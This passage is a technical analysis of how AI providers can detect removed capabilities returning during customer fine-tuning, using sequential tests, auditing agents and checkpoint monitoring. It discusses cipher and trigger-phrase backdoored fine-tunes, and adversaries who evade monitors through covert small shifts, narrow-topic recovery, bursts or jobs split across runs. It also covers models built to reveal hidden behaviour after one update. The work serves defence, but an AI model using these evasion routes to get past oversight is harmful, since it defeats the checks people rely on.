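Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a test of this kind, which they call Behavioral Shift Auditing. It needs answers from the two models but no access to their weights, so an outside regulator could run it too. The gambler again starts with £1, and for each prompt the test does the following:

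1. Send the prompt to the original model and to the fine-tuned one.
2. Score each answer from 0 to 1 for the behaviour in question, such as toxicity. Call the scores b for the original model and b′ for the fine-tuned one.
3. Multiply the gambler's money by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε, where φ is a small neural network and ε is the tolerance. The network's output stays between −q and q, for some q below ½.
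4. Raise an alarm if the money has reached 1/α. Otherwise, retrain φ on all the answers so far and go on to the next prompt.

The network learns to give higher values to scores that have become rarer since fine-tuning. If φ is 0.1 for the original model's answer and −0.2 for the new one, the money grows by 30% before the division. φ is trained only on earlier answers, so the gambler commits to each bet before seeing its result.

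The tolerance ε is the most that the average of φ may differ between the two models, for any permitted network. If the true difference is at most ε, the average factor is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. The chance of a false alarm is then at most α, however long the test runs.

For a removed capability, the score could be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The largest possible difference in φ is then 2q times the change in accuracy. With q just under ½, a tolerance of three percentage points gives an ε of about 0.03. The provider would have to make the test one-sided, because the original version also raises an alarm when accuracy falls.

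The tolerance can also make the test much less sensitive than it looks. Suppose fine-tuning turns 15% of the answers from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, so accuracy rises by ten points. The best possible bet gains about 2.6% per question, but the division by e^0.03 takes away 3%. The money therefore tends to shrink, and the test will probably miss the rise, even though it is more than three times the tolerance. Richter and colleagues' proof that the test eventually detects larger changes assumes that the network finds a bet that still gains after the division, and none exists here. Smaller bets solve the problem. With q = 0.2, the same three-point tolerance gives an ε of 0.012, the best bet gains about 1.3% per question after the division, and the money reaches a threshold of 20 in roughly 230 questions.

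### Results on Llama, Gemma and Mistral

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma 1.1 and Mistral) by fine-tuning them on 50,000 unsafe answers. They saved ten checkpoints of each and tested whether each checkpoint differed in toxicity from its original model, with α at 5% and up to 2,000 prompts. Even for the Llama checkpoints closest to the original, the test detected a difference in almost 80% of the 48 repeats. It needed fewer prompts, often a few hundred, for checkpoints that had changed more. To measure false alarms, they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%, which means at most one false alarm per model in 24 repeats of up to 4,000 prompts.

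In a second experiment, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of harmless, ordinary tasks, and its average toxicity rose each time. They set the tolerance at 0.0038, the difference that changing only the sampling settings had produced, and the test flagged all five models in every repeat. The model trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences changed the most, more than a version of Llama deliberately trained to refuse less. A provider with a tolerance this strict would stop most harmless jobs.

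It is hard to choose a larger tolerance for a score like toxicity, because the estimated distance between two models kept growing as Richter and colleagues gave the network more data. When answers are scored as right or wrong, the provider can set the tolerance directly in points of accuracy.

The experiment closest to a gain in capability compared two models on translation. Llama 3 had an average score of 0.17, and Aya-23-8B, a model built for many languages, had 0.30. The test detected the difference after 100 prompts in nearly all of 32 runs. But Aya is a separate model, not a fine-tuned Llama, and none of the experiments measured hazardous knowledge. Richter and colleagues also warn that their test isn't designed to find changes confined to a few special inputs.

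### Showing that a capability is absent

An audit that raises no alarm doesn't show that the capability is absent, because the audit may have been too short. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reverse the hypotheses in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (listed for 2026 by the machine-learning conference ICML). Their null hypothesis is that the model succeeds at a dangerous task at or above a set rate, and the evaluator must gather enough evidence to reject it. They report that when the capability is absent, an SPRT gives the same guarantees as a fixed-size test with up to 40% fewer trials on average.

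For example, a provider might want to rule out a success rate of 10% on hazardous tasks, and expect a model without the capability to succeed on 2% by luck. A fixed-size test could set 76 tasks and clear the model if it succeeded on three or fewer. This would wrongly clear a model with a 10% success rate just under 5% of the time, and fail to clear one with a 2% success rate about 7% of the time. An SPRT with similar error rates needs about 50 tasks on average for the 2% model, a third fewer than the fixed-size test. If the model fails every task, the SPRT clears it after about 35.

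Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones were too small to support the policy claims based on them. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how large such evaluations need to be. Red-teaming means trying to provoke harmful output. If a model gives a harmful answer to a share p of prompts, the chance that n independent prompts all get harmless answers is (1 − p)^n. The table uses 520 prompts because AdvBench, a widely used set, has that many.

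| True rate of harmful answers | Chance that 520 prompts find none | Prompts needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |

A clean result can therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on the harm rates being compared. If none of 520 prompts produces a harmful response, the odds of a 1% harm rate against a 0.5% rate fall by a factor of about 14. The odds of a 0.1% rate against a 0.05% rate fall by a factor of only 1.3. Near-duplicate prompts weaken the evidence further. If the prompts come in groups of ten similar ones and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 274 independent ones.

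This arithmetic applies only to free-form answers, since a model will always get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. The return of a removed capability can also be easier to detect than rare misbehaviour. In the relearning experiments, accuracy rose by 20 points or more across whole subjects, which a few hundred questions would reveal. A return confined to one narrow topic would be harder to detect, because it might affect only one question in a thousand.

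Kaur also asks evaluators for a *positive control*, a model known to have the capability, to show that the audit can find it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their evaluations detect the capability in them. A provider worried about relearning could use the original model from before unlearning, or an unlearned copy in which it has deliberately restored the capability. Suppose that a full attempt by a red team finds the capability in 90% of such models and wrongly reports it in 10% of models without it. One clean attempt then divides the odds that the capability is present by nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence about whether the harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%.

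### Agents that audit a fine-tuning job

Having a red team test every customer's fine-tuning job would be expensive, so Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used a language model instead in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. Their agent, Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, query both the original and the fine-tuned model, write code and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

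Egler and colleagues tested the agent on eight harmful fine-tunes of OpenAI models and five benign ones. The harmful set included models trained to answer in a cipher, models that misbehaved only after a trigger phrase, and one trained on data that was 99% harmless. All eight had evaded existing defences. The agent audited every model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows the share of audits of harmful models in which the agent caught the harmful fine-tune, at a 1% false positive rate on benign models.

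| Tools | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 20.3% |
| The same, plus a benchmark the agent could adapt | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

Access to the training data raised the detection rate from 1.4% to 20.3% for an agent that could question the models. The data often contained the information needed to carry out the attack. In one audit, the agent learned a cipher from three training examples and used it to ask how to make a bomb. The original model failed to decode the question, but the fine-tuned model answered it. An agent without the data would have had little reason to try that cipher.

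The 56.2% detection rate is fragile because its 1% false-positive rate represents a single audit out of 100. With no false positives allowed, the same agent's detection rate fell to 6.2%. The true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 5%, and even that estimate assumes that 20 audits of the same model are independent. Running ten audits and having another agent review them and do its own investigation was more stable. Using only the training data and questions to the models, this approach detected 49.4% with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit.

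Some of the false positives were arguably correct. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. Others were mistakes that would matter to customers in biology. The agent gave high risk scores to a harmless model trained on proteins and disease because it misclassified the data as false medical information.

None of the eight attacks was designed to restore removed knowledge, so the detection rates may not hold for that case. Reading the fine-tuning data might work less well, since Hu and colleagues restored hazardous biology knowledge with general background text that contained no direct answers. Questioning the model might work better, because the unlearned models in the relearning experiments used the regained knowledge to answer ordinary questions, without a cipher or trigger.

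### What hosted fine-tuning services check

Providers describe simpler checks. According to OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each finished model in 13 categories, such as harassment, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. Each category has a fixed pass threshold, and if too many answers fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories were responsible. None of the categories specifically covers knowledge of biological weapons or hacking, so a model that had regained such knowledge might well pass. OpenAI also seems to screen training data. Its customer forum, the OpenAI Developer Community, has threads from 2025 about files the company rejected as unsafe.

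According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the company checks both training data and finished models for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, using thresholds that customers can't change. Microsoft tests a finished model by simulating a conversation with it, and says it keeps only the verdict on whether the model can be deployed. That protects customers' privacy, but a provider that wanted a benign baseline would also need the scores, and from many past jobs. Microsoft has mentioned "hundreds of customers" for its fine-tuned GPT-4o models, which may be enough to supply the 59 harmless runs that the simplest calibration rule requires, but perhaps not the 2,995 that the strictest requires.

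Neither the June 2026 version of OpenAI's guide nor Microsoft's 2025 guide describes a safety check during training or any sequential rule. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also offers fine-tuning, and its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks at a later stage, on models' inputs and outputs while customers use them.

Tools for measuring a model during a fine-tuning run already exist. In reinforcement fine-tuning, where a grader rewards good answers, Microsoft now shows customers the model's answers and grades at each checkpoint. Previously, customers could evaluate only the finished model, and a badly chosen grader could waste a whole run. The feature is meant to save money and improve quality, but a provider could use the same system to test every checkpoint for a removed capability.

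Developers also watch for dangerous capabilities when they train their own leading models. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how some track benchmark scores and the loss on technical text during training, and test more thoroughly if they see a jump. A few have begun to build dashboards that show these indicators in real time, though the report says this is not yet established practice. It recommends looking for departures from historical patterns but gives no threshold for what counts as a departure and no false-alarm rate.

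Existing checks cause false alarms. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that a dataset for planning data analysis passed the final check but later failed it with the same settings. A reply says that OpenAI had released an update to prevent a recurrence. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) describes a job that Microsoft's data check blocked because it flagged 70 items as violent, although the customer needed those items to train a classifier.

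Data screening can also flag ordinary data and miss harmful examples. When Egler and colleagues ran their datasets through OpenAI's moderation tool, it flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer, an ordinary dataset. It flagged none of the small number of harmful examples they had hidden among HelpSteer data for one of their attacks.

### Waiting for the end or monitoring during the run

If the provider releases nothing until the final audit, waiting until then to detect a returned capability adds little safety risk. A capability that returns at step 20 harms nobody outside the company while the model stays on the provider's machines. The main loss is the computing time spent on a model that the provider then blocks.

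That loss is small for ordinary jobs. Egler and colleagues paid an average of $120 for a fine-tuning job and about $1 for a basic audit, which used the training data and questions to both models and took several minutes. The audit with all tools cost more. If a removed capability returns in one job in 1,000 and a monitor stops each of those jobs halfway, it saves $60 per 1,000 jobs, or 6 cents a job. If the monitor also raises false alarms in 2% of harmless jobs, and each leads to a $1 audit, the saving falls by 2 cents a job. A more thorough evaluation would cost far more and take longer. Frontier Model Forum reports that detailed assessments of leading models can take from a few days to a couple of weeks, a delay few customers would accept for a false alarm on a small job.

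A final audit also uses questions more efficiently than a monitor does. A monitor that uses 100 questions at each of 20 checkpoints uses 2,000 in all, but it has to make a decision after every 100. A final audit can test one model on all 1,273 WMDP biology questions before making a decision. If accuracy was 30% before training, a limit of 35% would wrongly flag about 0.3% of unchanged models because of sampling noise, and would miss about 0.4% of models whose accuracy had returned to 40%. Testing the original and fine-tuned models on the same questions would reduce both errors. However, a final audit is as vulnerable to a wrong baseline as a monitor is.

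False alarms are a bigger problem for an auditing agent. At the detection and false-positive rates that Egler and colleagues report, 10,000 harmless jobs would produce 100 false alarms. If the capability returned in ten other jobs, the agent would catch five or six of them, so about 5% of its alarms would be real, close to the share calculated earlier for a monitor with an average run length of 1,000 checkpoints. It seems better to test models directly on the removed subject first, then have the agent investigate those that fail.

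The case for waiting until fine-tuning ends to audit a model is weaker if the customer receives any weights or outputs before the audit. OpenAI saves a checkpoint after each pass through the data and lets customers use the last three, and its guide describes no separate safety check for them. Thinking Machines lets customers download trained weights. Microsoft shows customers the model's answers at each checkpoint, which could reveal hazardous information if a customer asked for it in their prompts. A provider could audit every checkpoint before showing it to the customer, but would then need a sequential rule to control false alarms from repeated testing during the run.

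Monitoring also becomes more valuable as runs get longer and more expensive. A developer that trains its own model for weeks could lose much more than $60 by finding a problem at the end. The Frontier Model Forum also points out that some capabilities could be dangerous before release if someone stole the weights during training. Scores recorded during the run would help the developer find the data responsible and resume from an earlier checkpoint, whereas with only a final audit it may have to start again.

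A provider could also use the monitor to decide how thoroughly to audit each finished model. For 10,000 jobs, a basic audit of each would cost about $10,000. Ten audits of each would cost $100,000, not including the cost of the agent that reviews them. If the monitor flagged 2% of the jobs for ten audits, the extra cost would be about $2,000. No published study appears to have tried this, and the saving depends on how often a model regains a removed capability without the monitor detecting it.

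## Limits against an adversary who adapts

An adaptive adversary is a customer who knows or guesses how the monitor works and tries to restore the removed capability through changes that the monitor detects slowly or not at all. This makes the detection delays less reliable, because they assume that the size of the change does not depend on the monitor. The limits on false alarms still hold, because they concern harmless jobs.

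### Changes that shrink as the false-alarm limit tightens

If the divergence D stays fixed, a hundredfold increase in the average run length to a false alarm, γ, adds only a few observations to the first-order detection delay, ln γ / D. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) instead considers an adversary who knows γ and makes a smaller change when γ is larger, which lowers D. The paper calls the adversary covert if the delay grows in proportion to γ. A real alarm then takes about as long to arrive as a false one, which makes it nearly useless.

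In the simplest case, scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and their average rises by μ, which gives D = μ²/2. If the provider monitors continuously, CUSUM with threshold h has exact formulas:

γ = (2/μ²)(e^h − h − 1)

delay = (2/μ²)(e^(−h) + h − 1).

The provider solves the first equation for h and substitutes the result into the second. With γ = 1,000 and a rise of one standard deviation, the first-order formula gives a delay of about 14 observations and the exact one about 10. For a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation, the first-order formula gives about 1,380. The average delay cannot be that long, because the test would raise an alarm after 1,000 observations on average even if nothing had changed. The exact delay is 243.

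| Rise, in standard deviations | First-order delay | Exact delay | Rise × exact delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 1,380 | 243 | 24 |
| 0.032 (1/√γ) | 13,800 | 563 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 138,000 | 818 | 8 |

The opponent becomes covert when the rise in the scores shrinks at least as fast as 1/√γ, where γ is the number of observations between two false alarms. Over γ observations, a rise of μ adds γμ to the total score, while noise typically changes it by √γ. At μ = 1/√γ the two amounts are equal, so even γ observations are too few to detect the rise reliably.

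In their 2026 paper, Ramtin and colleagues prove the same for separate observations, such as checkpoints. The formula for the delay depends on the size of γD, which is roughly the evidence that would build up over one average run length. If γD is large, the delay is about ln(γD)/D. For the shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, this gives 322, which is much closer to 243 than 1,380 is. If γD approaches a constant, the delay is a fixed fraction of γ, and if γD shrinks to zero, the delay approaches γ. A change in the spread of the scores also adds to D. If the variance rises from 1 to 1 + σ², D is about μ²/2 + σ⁴/4 for small changes.

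A more sophisticated test would not help, because the theory already assumes that CUSUM is tuned to the exact size of the change, and CUSUM is optimal in that case.

### Total damage

The last column of the table shows what Ramtin and colleagues call total damage, the size of the change multiplied by how long it lasts before the alarm. This measure suits an attack that floods a network with traffic, where every second does more harm. A large change does a lot of damage per observation but triggers the alarm quickly, while a tiny one lasts longer but does little damage.

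The maximum lies in between, at a rise of about 3.3/√γ, and equals about 0.77√γ by the exact formulas. Tightening the false-alarm limit therefore increases the worst possible damage, an effect the first-order formula does not show. If the provider makes false alarms 100 times rarer, the damage from a rise of one standard deviation only doubles, from 10 to 20, but the worst possible damage grows tenfold, from 24 to 243.

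### A capability is a level, not a flow

This threat is much smaller when the signal measures a capability. In the worked example, with 100 questions per checkpoint and a benign rate of 30%, one standard deviation is 4.6 percentage points. A tenth of that corresponds to about six of the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. A model that stays at this level for 243 checkpoints still answers only about six more questions correctly than before, because the gain does not accumulate across checkpoints. An adversary who wants the capability back has to raise the model's accuracy, which also raises the signal.

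A better question for a provider is how far an attacker could push the system without ever setting off the alarm. Murguia and Ruths (2017) calculated this in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* for false sensor readings in systems such as a chemical reactor. In the worked example, a lasting rise of almost five points, to just under CUSUM's break-even rate of 34.9%, could go unnoticed in a 20-checkpoint job. A full return would be much larger. Das and Roy's gradient-ascent model was back at 61.0% within 25 steps, 31 points above the example's baseline. An attacker could therefore keep about a sixth of that recovery without being noticed.

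Increasing accuracy slowly to its full level doesn't help the adversary much either. The table shows where CUSUM raises the alarm if accuracy climbs steadily from 30% and every score equals its expected value.

| Rise per checkpoint | Checkpoints to the alarm | Accuracy at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4 | 50% |
| 2 points | 6 | 42% |
| 1 point | 10 | 40% |
| 0.5 points | 18 | 39% |
| 0.1 points | 67 | 36.7% |

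A slower climb takes longer to detect, but the alarm comes at a lower accuracy. For climbs of up to two points per checkpoint, that accuracy is far below 61%. Noise will probably make these alarms come earlier. Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang (2018), in *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid*, show that the average CUSUM value is at least as high as the value computed from average scores.

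There is also a general theory of changes that grow. According to Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, the best achievable delay is, to first order, the number of observations after which the accumulated divergence reaches ln γ. For a score that rises by r standard deviations per checkpoint, the divergence at the i-th checkpoint is (ri)²/2. The total after n checkpoints is about r²n³/6, which gives

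delay ≈ (6 ln γ / r²)^(1/3).

At one percentage point per checkpoint, r is 0.22 and the delay is 9.5 checkpoints, close to the ten in the table. Making false alarms 100 times rarer adds fewer than two checkpoints, so a strict false-alarm limit delays detection only slightly when the opponent has to raise the capability all the way to a useful level.

For a rise of 0.1 points per checkpoint, the formula gives 44 checkpoints and an accuracy of 34.4%, somewhat better than the 67 checkpoints in the table, but only if the provider designs the test for such a slow rise. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (2023) analyses a CUSUM built around the least favourable behaviour, which here is the slowest rise the provider wants to catch. If that behaviour changes over time, the provider can't update a single running number and has to recompute the statistic from stored scores,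 which is easy with a few dozen checkpoints. The main drawback is that slow harmless drift looks much like a slow return, so the provider needs a better baseline.

The argument from levels has one important exception. An opponent who wants the capability back on only one narrow topic can regain all of it and stay nearly covert. Suppose the topic accounts for 13 of the 1,273 questions, and accuracy on those questions rises from 30% to 61%. Overall accuracy then rises by 0.3 points, or 0.07 standard deviations, and even a test designed for that exact rise would need more than 300 checkpoints to detect it.

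The provider can remedy this by running a separate CUSUM for each topic. With 98 topics of about 13 questions each, the provider raises the threshold by ln 98, from 6.9 to 11.5, and the first-order delay is about four checkpoints if answers are independent. But it then has to ask all 1,273 questions at every checkpoint instead of 100.

### A signal that misses the ability

All of these bounds apply to the signal, but a model can have knowledge that its scores don't reflect. Some of the harmful fine-tuned models that Egler and colleagues audited gave dangerous answers only in a cipher or after a trigger phrase. If the scores stay the same after the capability returns, D is zero and changing the threshold won't help detect it.

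One defense is to monitor several signals of different kinds, such as answer probabilities, graded free-form answers and the reversal of the weight change. Running a separate CUSUM on each of five signals raises the required threshold by ln 5, which adds only about 0.7 checkpoints to the detection delay in the worked example. The extra compute is a larger drawback, especially for graded answers.

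*Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2026) considers a monitor that can take only one kind of measurement at a time, with a limit on how often it may use each kind before a change. The paper's algorithm minimises the worst-case average detection delay over families of possible changes, in the limit of rare false alarms. A provider could use it to mix frequent multiple-choice tests with occasional graded answers. The guarantee covers only changes in the assumed families, so it does not cover an ability that returns while every chosen signal stays at its baseline.

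Secrecy also helps. Kurt and colleagues point out that attackers can control a detector's statistic only on average, because the measurements are random, and that attackers would have to see every measurement to calculate the statistic Kurt and colleagues use. A customer who sees neither the questions nor the scores can only guess how close the job is to an alarm. However, the WMDP questions are public, and a private set of similar quality would be expensive.

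The provider can also read the training data, which doesn't depend on the capability being detectable in the model. Reading the data made Egler and colleagues' auditing agents much more effective, but it takes away some of customers' privacy and can miss cases where harmless-looking text restores the capability.

### Returns that come and go

CUSUM is designed to detect lasting changes. Kurt and colleagues studied attackers who feed false readings into a power grid in short bursts, so that the accumulated evidence shrinks between bursts. They recommend running two more tests alongside CUSUM. One raises an alarm on any single measurement with a high enough likelihood ratio. The other compares a recent window of measurements with their distribution during normal operation and requires no assumptions about the attack. The combination gives more false alarms than any of the three tests alone,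 so all three need higher thresholds.

Fine-tuning is less exposed to this problem than a power grid. Grid readings return to normal once the false data stops, apart from some lingering effect on the estimates, but a restored capability stays in the weights until later training removes it. If accuracy is at 40% when the customer switches to harmless data, it will often stay near 40%, and CUSUM will keep adding 2.26 per checkpoint. This protection requires a signal that measures the capability's current level. A monitor that uses the *change* since the last checkpoint, which has advantages when activations drift, would lose its evidence during every pause.

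Some capabilities return and then fade, as Hu and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues observed. Liang and colleagues show that a fading change remains detectable if it fades slowly enough, but their guarantee fails if the divergence per observation falls as fast as 1/n. For a brief peak, a limit on the score at a single checkpoint works better than CUSUM. If accuracy is 50% at one checkpoint and then drops back, CUSUM starting from zero detects the peak 46% of the time, while a limit of 47 right answers out of 100 detects it 76% of the time. Running both tests raises the false alarm rate from about one in 5,000 checkpoints to at most about one in 2,200.

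A return might also fit entirely between two checkpoints. If the provider always measures at every tenth step, a customer who knows this could in principle have the capability for five steps without the monitor testing for it. Measuring at a randomly chosen step within each block of ten gives the provider a 44–50% chance of testing during those five steps. But the gap between measurements can then reach 19 steps, and the average wait from a lasting return to the next measurement grows from about 5 steps to 5.8.

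Releasing only checkpoints that the provider has tested is probably more effective, because the customer then cannot use a capability that appears and disappears between tests. However, this gives customers fewer checkpoints to choose from.

### Training divided among several jobs

A monitor that restarts with every job can miss a capability that returns gradually over several jobs. In the worked example, each job could raise the score by almost five points and probably not trigger an alarm. If the provider used that higher score as the baseline for the next job, six or seven jobs could restore the full 31 points.

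The provider should therefore measure every job against the original unlearned model and carry the CUSUM statistic from one job to the next. It can attach the baseline and the statistic to the model instead of the customer's account. Each job then starts with the statistic of the fine-tuned model it continues from, or with a new one if it starts from the original model. Guo and colleagues' monitor for lost safety training likewise keeps the original model as its baseline, even after a repair.

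Carrying the statistic over from one job to the next does not weaken the bound on false alarms. With a threshold of 1,000, ten jobs of 20 checkpoints each have at most a 20% chance of any false alarm, whether or not the statistic restarts with each job. The drawback is that harmless drift also adds up across jobs. If one harmless job can raise the score by two points, ten in a row might raise it by far more than a tolerance calibrated on single jobs allows. The provider would have to calibrate on whole series of jobs, and it will have fewer of those in its records.

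### What tests before an update can certify

Passing every test so far may reveal little about how a model will behave after the next training step. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on black-box tests, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs. The proof starts from a set of forbidden question-and-answer pairs. A model passes if it gives none of the forbidden answers, and it is robust to a dataset if it still gives none after one gradient step on that dataset, whatever the step size.

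Under mild conditions, the theorem holds for any set of forbidden pairs and any dataset, including a harmless one. It shows that a model that passes need not be robust, and that no black-box test can certify that it is, even with unlimited questions.

Different weights can compute the same function but respond differently to training. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by w₁ × w₂. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input, so no test of the outputs before training could distinguish the two models. One training step on an input of 1, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a loss gradient of −1 with respect to the output, raises each weight by 0.01 times the other weight. The first model's weights become (1.01, 1.01) and its output rises from 1 to 1.02. The second model's weights become (10.001, 0.2) and its output rises from 1 to 2.00.

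The proof inserts a matrix and its inverse between two layers, which changes the gradients but leaves the function the same. The number of forbidden answers a model can hide this way grows in proportion to its number of hidden units.

Bakman and colleagues then prepared two language models to behave normally until an update. One test used facts about fictitious authors that the models were supposed to have forgotten. The table gives both models' scores on those facts, from 0 (none came back) to 1 (all came back).

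| One gradient step on | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (before the update) | 0 | 0 |
| the general instructions used in preparation | 1 | 1 |
| other instructions from the same collection | 1 | 1 |
| instructions from a different collection | 1 | 0.175 |
| school mathematics problems | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary version of Llama stayed at 0 throughout, and the ordinary Mistral stayed between 0.10 and 0.15.

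Under the theorem, a monitor can still detect a return because it measures the model after each update, but a flat score can't guarantee future safety. A capability could be absent at one step and fully present at the next, in which case no test, however sensitive, would give advance warning. A black-box audit of a finished model has the same weakness if the customer will train that model further.

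It is unclear how much this matters for hosted fine-tuning. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that such fragile models arise in ordinary training. They made theirs by controlling the training algorithm, whereas a hosted customer usually chooses only the data. They leave attacks that work through data alone to future work. A provider that did the unlearning itself is therefore less exposed than one that accepts weights from elsewhere.

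In a two-page summary of the work, Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification has to examine the weights, the update rule or the model's behaviour after updates. Checking behaviour after updates is the easiest for a provider, which can give a private copy of the model a few small updates and test it after each one. Each update dataset needs its own round of testing, and a clean result covers only the datasets tested. In the experiment above, a provider that tested only updates on mathematics problems would have cleared both prepared models.

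### Fine-tuning outside the provider's control

None of these defences works on a copy of the model that the customer trains elsewhere. The provider can keep the weights on its own machines, but it will lose customers who want to run their models themselves. Once it releases the weights, the remaining protection is a removal method that resists relearning, which delays the capability's return but may not prevent it.
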